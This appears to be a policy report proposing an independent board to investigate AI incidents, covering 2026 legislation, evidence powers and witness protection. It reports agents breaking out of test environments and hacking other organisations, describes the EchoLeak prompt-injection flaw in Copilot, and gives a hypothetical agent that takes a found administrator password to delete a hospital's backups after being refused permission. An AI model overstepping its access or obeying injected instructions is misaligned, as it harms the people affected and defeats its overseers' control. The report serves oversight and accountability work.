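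The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and it is unclear what penalty a company would face for staying silent, even though "must" sounds binding. Companies may still have good reasons to comply, since the government can make their business difficult in other ways. Without a published process, outsiders can't tell what a disclosure has to contain, and a company could probably omit any explanation of its own decisions.

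The day after the task force gave Michael this assignment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published more detailed guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance is explicitly voluntary. It introduces the idea of a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the limits its operator has set. Unlike three of SB 53's four kinds of incident, a control incident doesn't require actual harm, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

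One of Anthropic's Claude models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. This looks like a control incident, but it caused no known injury or large loss, so it probably falls below California's threshold unless the model also deceived Anthropic.

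The unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would probably have counted too. The guidance also covers near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't alter, find the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before resuming operation.

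This is good advice, and an honest review that followed it could uncover organizational causes. But the company still performs the analysis, and an engineer could identify a flaw in an internal service as the root cause and stop there, as OpenAI's responders largely did in July. A company can also ignore the guidance.

SB 53 could make some voluntary federal guidance on reporting enforceable. California's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the substitute would violate California law if it failed to meet those standards. This duty would apply only to companies that opted in, and the arrangement would not create an outside investigator.

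### California's auditors and verification organizations

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws intended to give companies less control over how their own safety is judged. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for risk and recommend improvements. A California State Assembly analysis calls them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

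Neither system is operating yet. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* gives January 1, 2028, as the deadline under SB 813 and January 1, 2029, as the deadline for the auditor registry. Newsom told state agencies to move faster in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which requires them to publish application rules for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and to complete the first stage of work on the auditor law by December 1, 2027.

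These organizations could prevent some incidents, for example by noticing that a test environment has a route to the internet. But they will mainly assess what a model might do and whether its safeguards are adequate. An incident investigator has to find out what people knew on a particular day and why they acted as they did, including details that model testing may not reveal, such as who approved OpenAI's July 7 restart.

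In aviation, the FAA certifies aircraft and a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates accidents. The 737 MAX inquiries had to examine the FAA's certification of the plane. A verification organization that investigated the failure of an AI model it had approved would have a conflict of interest, because its own mistake might be one of the causes.

California may soon change its rules. In an executive order, Newsom asked for a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover recent losses of control. On November 18 his administration recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The four new measures highlighted in the announcement were baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency shutdown powers, and the authority to limit AI that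 improves itself. They did not include an independent body to investigate past incidents.

On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare for laws that legislators had drafted but not yet passed. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, was more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call a special session. In November Becerra promised to work with legislators on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

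## The powers and protections an AI investigation would need

If companies had to report more incidents, the public would hear about more failures, but not necessarily about why managers had let them happen. Finding out why would take an outside investigator with legal authority to ask. Aviation has such an investigator. Hanson reported that Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Newsweek, "Software has no standing equivalent."

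A law creating an AI investigator would have to specify when an investigation starts, who runs it, what evidence it can demand, how it protects witnesses and who controls the report. Past inquiries have gone wrong on each of these points, and their failures are a good guide to what the law should contain.

### Proposals in 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments at several companies, experts called for a new federal investigative agency. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes the argument that the harms had been limited so far, but that "luck is no substitute for the law". More detailed proposals followed. GovAI published its brief on September 18, and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a bill the next week. On November 17, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced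 the ROOT CAUSE Act. The table draws on GovAI, Hanson, and Johnson's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026).

| | GovAI's brief | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Advice to policymakers in the US and EU | Senate bill | House bill with a sponsor from each party |
| Investigator | Independent, for sufficiently serious cases | Five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms | A board inside CISA |
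| Subject | Incidents and near misses, including in training, testing and internal use | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Cyber and AI incidents |
| Result | Plans to fix failures, with follow-up, and lessons for the whole industry | Reviews that assign no legal fault or liability | Root causes and recommendations |

Markey's board would look much like the NTSB, with five-year terms, no more than three members from one party, and the power to subpoena witnesses. Its main weakness is the narrow range of incidents it could investigate. Hugging Face is a private company, so the 2026 breach would qualify only if its site counted as critical infrastructure, or if the board took the case as part of its work on weaknesses in the AI supply chain. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would not qualify, because it did not involve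 hacking by an agent.

The ROOT CAUSE Act has support from both parties, but the board's ties to CISA could create conflicts of interest. CISA helps protect federal networks, so its own mistakes may contribute to an incident. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers also want CISA to coordinate more closely with technology providers. An agency that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to treat it leniently. The new board's value would depend on whether it could subpoena internal records, who chose its members, and whether CISA could edit or delay a report. An earlier bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has the more modest aim of improving how the government tracks and processes AI incidents.

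Both board bills are in committee and will lapse on January 3, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Rob Silvers, the former chair of the Cyber Safety Review Board, told Newsweek that many people in cybersecurity hoped the new Congress would take up the bipartisan bill.

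Existing law may be enough to punish an AI company that breaks a rule, but a rushed launch may not break any. The FAA's internal review found that Boeing had complied with every regulation on an aircraft model that crashed twice. Some lawmakers doubt that new legislation is necessary. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at a House hearing on December 2, Democrats signaled that they would investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. White also described members as indicating that current law might be enough, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

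### When an investigation starts

The law should separate a company's duty to notify the board from the board's duty to investigate. The duty to notify can be broad because a short notice takes little work. GovAI recommended that it cover near misses and anything a model causes during training, evaluation or internal use. Under a 24-hour version of that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the compromise its staff found on July 5, five days before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Someone outside the company could then have asked why it was restarting its tests.

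The trigger for an investigation should be an observable event, such as an agent accessing a system without authorization. California's law instead relies partly on the developer's own judgment of the risk. Withdrawing a product for safety reasons is also easy to observe, and using it as a trigger would cover cases like the GPT-4o update. But companies might hesitate to withdraw a faulty model if doing so brought in investigators, so a withdrawal should require a notice but not automatically start an investigation.

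No agency could investigate every notice in depth, and even the NTSB gives many cases only a short report. An AI board could be required to investigate whenever an agent broke into another organization's systems or a model contributed to a death or serious injury, and could choose among the remaining cases. If it also had to explain publicly why it declined a major case, officials could not quietly pass over one, as they did with the SolarWinds attack.

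A company may not know right away that its agents have breached a system. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026, and the company learned of it in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI did not notify him until September 10, when it emailed a general government inbox, according to Johnson. A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers a breach would not have started until August. Victims should be able to notify the board themselves, which requires knowing whose agent it was. This is one reason GovAI recommended more reliable ways of tracing agents.

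### Who appoints, pays and asks the questions

Board members should not owe their jobs to the company or to an agency whose work they may have to criticize. Markey's bill mostly achieves this, although his board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce. The Commerce Department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helped write the federal guidance on AI incidents, and the board might find that guidance inadequate.

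The board also needs a statute, since a single memo was enough to remove every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board. But a statute can still leave a board inside an existing department, as DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have done by keeping that board within homeland security. An AI board's members would need fixed terms and legal limits on the grounds for dismissing them. They could also stay in office until the Senate confirmed their successors, so that a president couldn't close the board by leaving seats vacant.

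Politicians could still control the board through its budget. Congress could make this harder by funding the board several years at a time, perhaps with a fee on the largest developers, set by a formula that no company could negotiate. These protections would make interference slower and more visible, but a president and Congress could still weaken the board if they both wanted to.

The statute should let the board choose its own questions, explicitly including questions about deadlines, budgets, staffing and lines of authority. The outside reviews at OpenAI and Cruise left out important questions of this kind because the companies had set the scope of the reviews. The board should also be able to examine regulators and outside evaluators. It should be free to conclude that an incident had no organizational cause, because readers will stop taking findings against management seriously if every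 report has to include one.

### Records of the model and of the managers

Investigators need two kinds of records, and researchers have described the technical kind in detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors include training data and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the tools an agent can use and the web pages it reads. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper uses this term to describe an agent's behavior, without claiming that the agent thinks as people do.

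A flaw called EchoLeak shows why investigators would need access to logs and design details. An attacker could email a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, and hidden instructions in the message could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories described the flaw but left out the logs and design details that could explain why Copilot complied. It may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The right fix depends on which happened.

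Ezell and colleagues drew on accident research, including an aviation system that classifies causes at four levels, with organizational influences at the top. Their own three groups of causes start below that level, with design and training. From the records they list, an investigator could learn that a company had changed a model's training, but not who approved the change or whether anyone objected. The first four rows of the table follow their work, and the last two add the kinds of records that investigators used at NASA, Boeing and Cruise.

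| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Prompts, written reasoning, actions and outputs, with times and identifiers |
| What could it reach? | Tools, versions, login details, permissions and errors |
| What had changed? | Logs of changes to training data, feedback, learning methods and supporting software |
| Would it happen again? | The same model version, settings and software environment |
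| Who approved the test or release? | Launch records, the results the approvers saw, and any objections |
| Why at that time? | Schedules, budgets, staff rosters, bonus terms, slides and messages |

Subpoena power should cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, because people who have left can otherwise refuse interviews, as some did at Cruise. A subpoena usually can't overcome legal privilege. But privilege generally covers communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the board should collect the original records and interview the staff itself.

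The records also have to still exist when investigators ask for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI took about two months to learn of the Australian breach, and by then a 30-day rule would have erased the evidence. GovAI recommended specifying which data developers must preserve. Ezell and colleagues suggested keeping logs longer in riskier settings and limiting which customers can have agreements that the developer will store nothing.

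Privacy is a good reason to delete customers' conversations, but a much weaker one to delete logs of internal tests. A law could require companies to keep the test logs for two years. After sending a notice, a company would also have to preserve the model and turn off automatic deletion of staff messages.

### Locked models and unreadable logs

Investigators can't rerun a model if its developer has closed off access to it, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face breach. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues proposed giving investigators secure access to the same model version and software environment that were used in the incident, either on the company's premises or through a special connection.

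A law could require the company to keep an encrypted copy of the model that opens only with two keys, one held by the company and one by the board. Neither could then run the model alone or destroy the other's access. The reruns would take place on isolated computers, and the board would first have to explain what it expected to learn and how it would contain the model. Some models may be too dangerous to restart, in which case the board would have to rely on logs and would be less sure what the model would have done in other circumstances.

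The logs can be too long for people to read, so investigators will have to use AI for much of the work, as METR and Redwood did. They should use models from more than one developer, preferably including one that had no part in the incident. To measure what the models miss, investigators can plant transcripts of known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the models flag.

People should also read a random sample of the transcripts, which can show that an AI reader is generally reliable but can't rule out a rare attack. Suppose the AI reader marks a million transcripts as harmless, and investigators check 300 of them at random and find nothing wrong. They can be about 95 percent confident that the reader was wrong about no more than 1 percent of the million, but that could still be 10,000 transcripts. To find a rare attack, investigators need other leads, such as a security alert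 or a victim's records.

A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's actions. Rerunning the model is a better test of what it was responding to.

These problems mostly affect the technical half of an investigation. The messages in which OpenAI's managers approved the July 7 restart would probably take an afternoon to read, so the difficulty of understanding AI is a poor reason to delay questions about management.

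### Witnesses and lawsuits

An engineer who skipped a check will be reluctant to admit it if the admission could end their career or help someone sue. Witnesses before the Columbia board had only a promise of confidentiality, and the operator in the Tempe crash had no such promise.

An AI law could bar employers from disciplining people for their statements to the board, and bar plaintiffs from using those statements in damages suits. It could specify in advance which members of Congress may read the statements. It should also override employment and severance contracts that would stop someone from talking to investigators.

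The law should protect only what a witness tells the board. Protecting the facts as well would shield people who deserve punishment and leave victims without evidence. Victims could still go to court for the same emails, logs and launch records. A witness who lied to the board would lose the protection. Prosecutors could use evidence they had gathered themselves but not the protected statements, since otherwise any sensible lawyer would tell a witness to say as little as possible.

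Companies have similar reasons to keep quiet. GovAI recommended piloting safe harbors, which are legal protections meant to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot is appropriate because it's unclear how much more candid companies would be. A company might also report an incident mainly to limit its penalties. A safe harbor could reduce fines for poor recordkeeping or an incomplete first notice, but it should not reduce penalties for the harm itself or for a deliberate false statement.

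### The final text and the company's answer

The company should see a draft so that it can correct errors and ask for redactions, but the board should decide which changes to make. Redactions should cover only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, such as an unrepaired software flaw or a training method. This is a narrower rule than the one for the METR and Redwood review. A missed deadline or an engineer's objection might embarrass a company, but neither is a trade secret. The board should mark each removal and give the reason, and a judge could settle disputes quickly.

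Companies would also reasonably worry about leaks from the board, since a collection of AI companies' models, logs and security flaws would be an obvious target for spies. The board could reduce the risk by leaving the models and most raw logs on company premises under seal, and taking away only what it needed for its findings. Leaking confidential evidence could be a crime. But too much secrecy would keep outsiders from checking the findings, as it did with the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft.

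Recommendations do little if companies can ignore them. GovAI's proposal would require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to confirm that they carried out their plans. An AI board could give a company 90 days to accept each recommendation or explain its refusal, and then publish the company's answer. The board should not be able to order the changes, because it might later have to investigate whether its own orders contributed to an accident.

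### The case for embedded assessors

AI companies have begun to offer a voluntary alternative. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

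In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements have advantages. They exist now, and no bill to create an investigation board is close to passing. Assessors who are already inside a company know its systems and don't have to spend the first weeks of an investigation learning them. They may notice a near miss while staff still remember it and the logs still exist. They can also see how people make decisions when nothing has gone wrong, which accident investigators rarely can.

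METR has shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Six people with continuing access should be able to learn much more than three reviewers did in six days at OpenAI.

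However, a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and it will be most tempted to do so after its worst failure. Johnson noted in September that AI companies controlled the scope, terms and timing of such work. The newer agreements give assessors more freedom, especially at Anthropic, but none of the announced terms lets an assessor compel an executive to explain a launch. Redactions in METR's review also kept relevant examples from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

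Embedded assessors would be more useful alongside a board than in place of one. They could notify it of near misses, explain the company's systems and testify about what they had seen. The law would have to protect their access when they did so, because assessors that could lose it over one unwelcome report wouldn't be very independent.

### Scarce experts and slow reports

An AI board would compete for staff with companies that pay far more than the government. Markey's board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics specialists, and it could borrow other experts through something like the NTSB's party system. The board would also need investigators who can interview people and read a budget, and they don't have to come from AI companies.

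Borrowing experts from industry risks capture, in which an agency comes to see problems as the industry does. An investigator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to criticize it. Full-time members, a waiting period before anyone takes a job at a company they investigated, and public recusals would all help. An AI board with subpoena power should probably have only full-time members, which goes further than Herr proposed for the Cyber Safety Review Board. These rules would make hiring harder, so a small, well-paid board would be a reasonable compromise.

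Speed is a more serious difficulty. An AI company might replace a model several times in the time the NTSB took to report on the Tempe crash. But approval procedures, incentives and reporting lines last longer than models, so a late organizational finding can still be useful when a technical one is out of date. The Columbia board's seven months would be a realistic target for a major AI case. An AI board could also publish the basic facts within a month and issue urgent recommendations at any time, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision.

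### A rushed launch, from trigger to finding

Suppose a company called Larkfield has promised to release a new agent at its conference on May 12. Company rules require testing 4,000 times whether the agent respects limits on its access. Training finishes late, so on May 6 the release team cuts the test to 400 runs, and the agent passes all of them. An engineer writes in the team's chat that 400 runs could easily miss a rare failure. The head of product replies that the date can't move.

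On June 2, the agent is maintaining a hospital's computers when the system denies it permission to free up storage. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and starts deleting backups. A technician happens to notice and disconnects it. The hospital can restore everything it lost, and no patient is harmed.

In its own postmortem, Larkfield might explain that training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks after a refusal, and promise a better test. A board with the powers described above could go further.

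| Day | Step | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital and Larkfield notify the board, and Larkfield preserves its logs, messages and model | Near-miss trigger and preservation duty |
| 3 | The board decides to examine the release decision as well as the agent | Authority to set scope |
| 10 | Investigators obtain the launch records and the team's chat | Subpoena power |
| 20 | The engineer, the head of product and others give statements | Protected testimony |
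| 30 | The board publishes the basic facts and urges companies to stop agents from using passwords they find | Control of the text |
| 45 | Investigators run the omitted test on the preserved model | Access to the model |
| 150 | Larkfield comments on the draft | Narrow redactions |
| 210 | The board publishes its final report | Control of the text |
| 300 | Larkfield's answer is due | Duty to answer |

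The chat shows schedule pressure, but not whether it mattered. To find out, investigators run the test 20,000 times and get 20 failures, or about one in 1,000. At that rate, a test of 400 runs has about a 67 percent chance of missing the fault, compared with about 2 percent for the full test. Cutting the test to meet the date therefore made Larkfield likely to miss a fault that the full test would almost certainly have found.

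Managers might have launched even if the model had failed the test, so investigators look at earlier releases. Larkfield had twice postponed a launch after a model failed this test, which suggests that it would have done so again. It had also shortened the test before three other launches, and none of those models caused any known harm. This is evidence that shortening the test usually does no damage. As in the pattern Vaughan described, that record also helps explain why the head of product, who sincerely believed that 400 runs were enough, did not treat the engineer's message as a warning.

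If the records had shown that the team cut the test because its servers had failed, with no deadline involved, the board would have had to name a different cause. Here it can write:

> The agent deleted the backups because its training had rewarded it for completing tasks after a system refused permission. Larkfield released it with this fault because managers shortened a required test by 90 percent to meet a conference date, and nobody outside the product team had authority to delay the release.

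Larkfield asks the board to remove the chat messages, all references to the conference, and details of its training method. The board removes the training details and the engineer's name but keeps the rest. It recommends that Larkfield give someone outside the product team the authority to delay a release, and that the company tell customers whenever it shortens a required safety test.

Larkfield accepts the first recommendation but rejects the second, arguing that following it would let competitors work out its launch plans. The board publishes both answers and calls the second unacceptable, because Larkfield could tell customers on the day of the launch.
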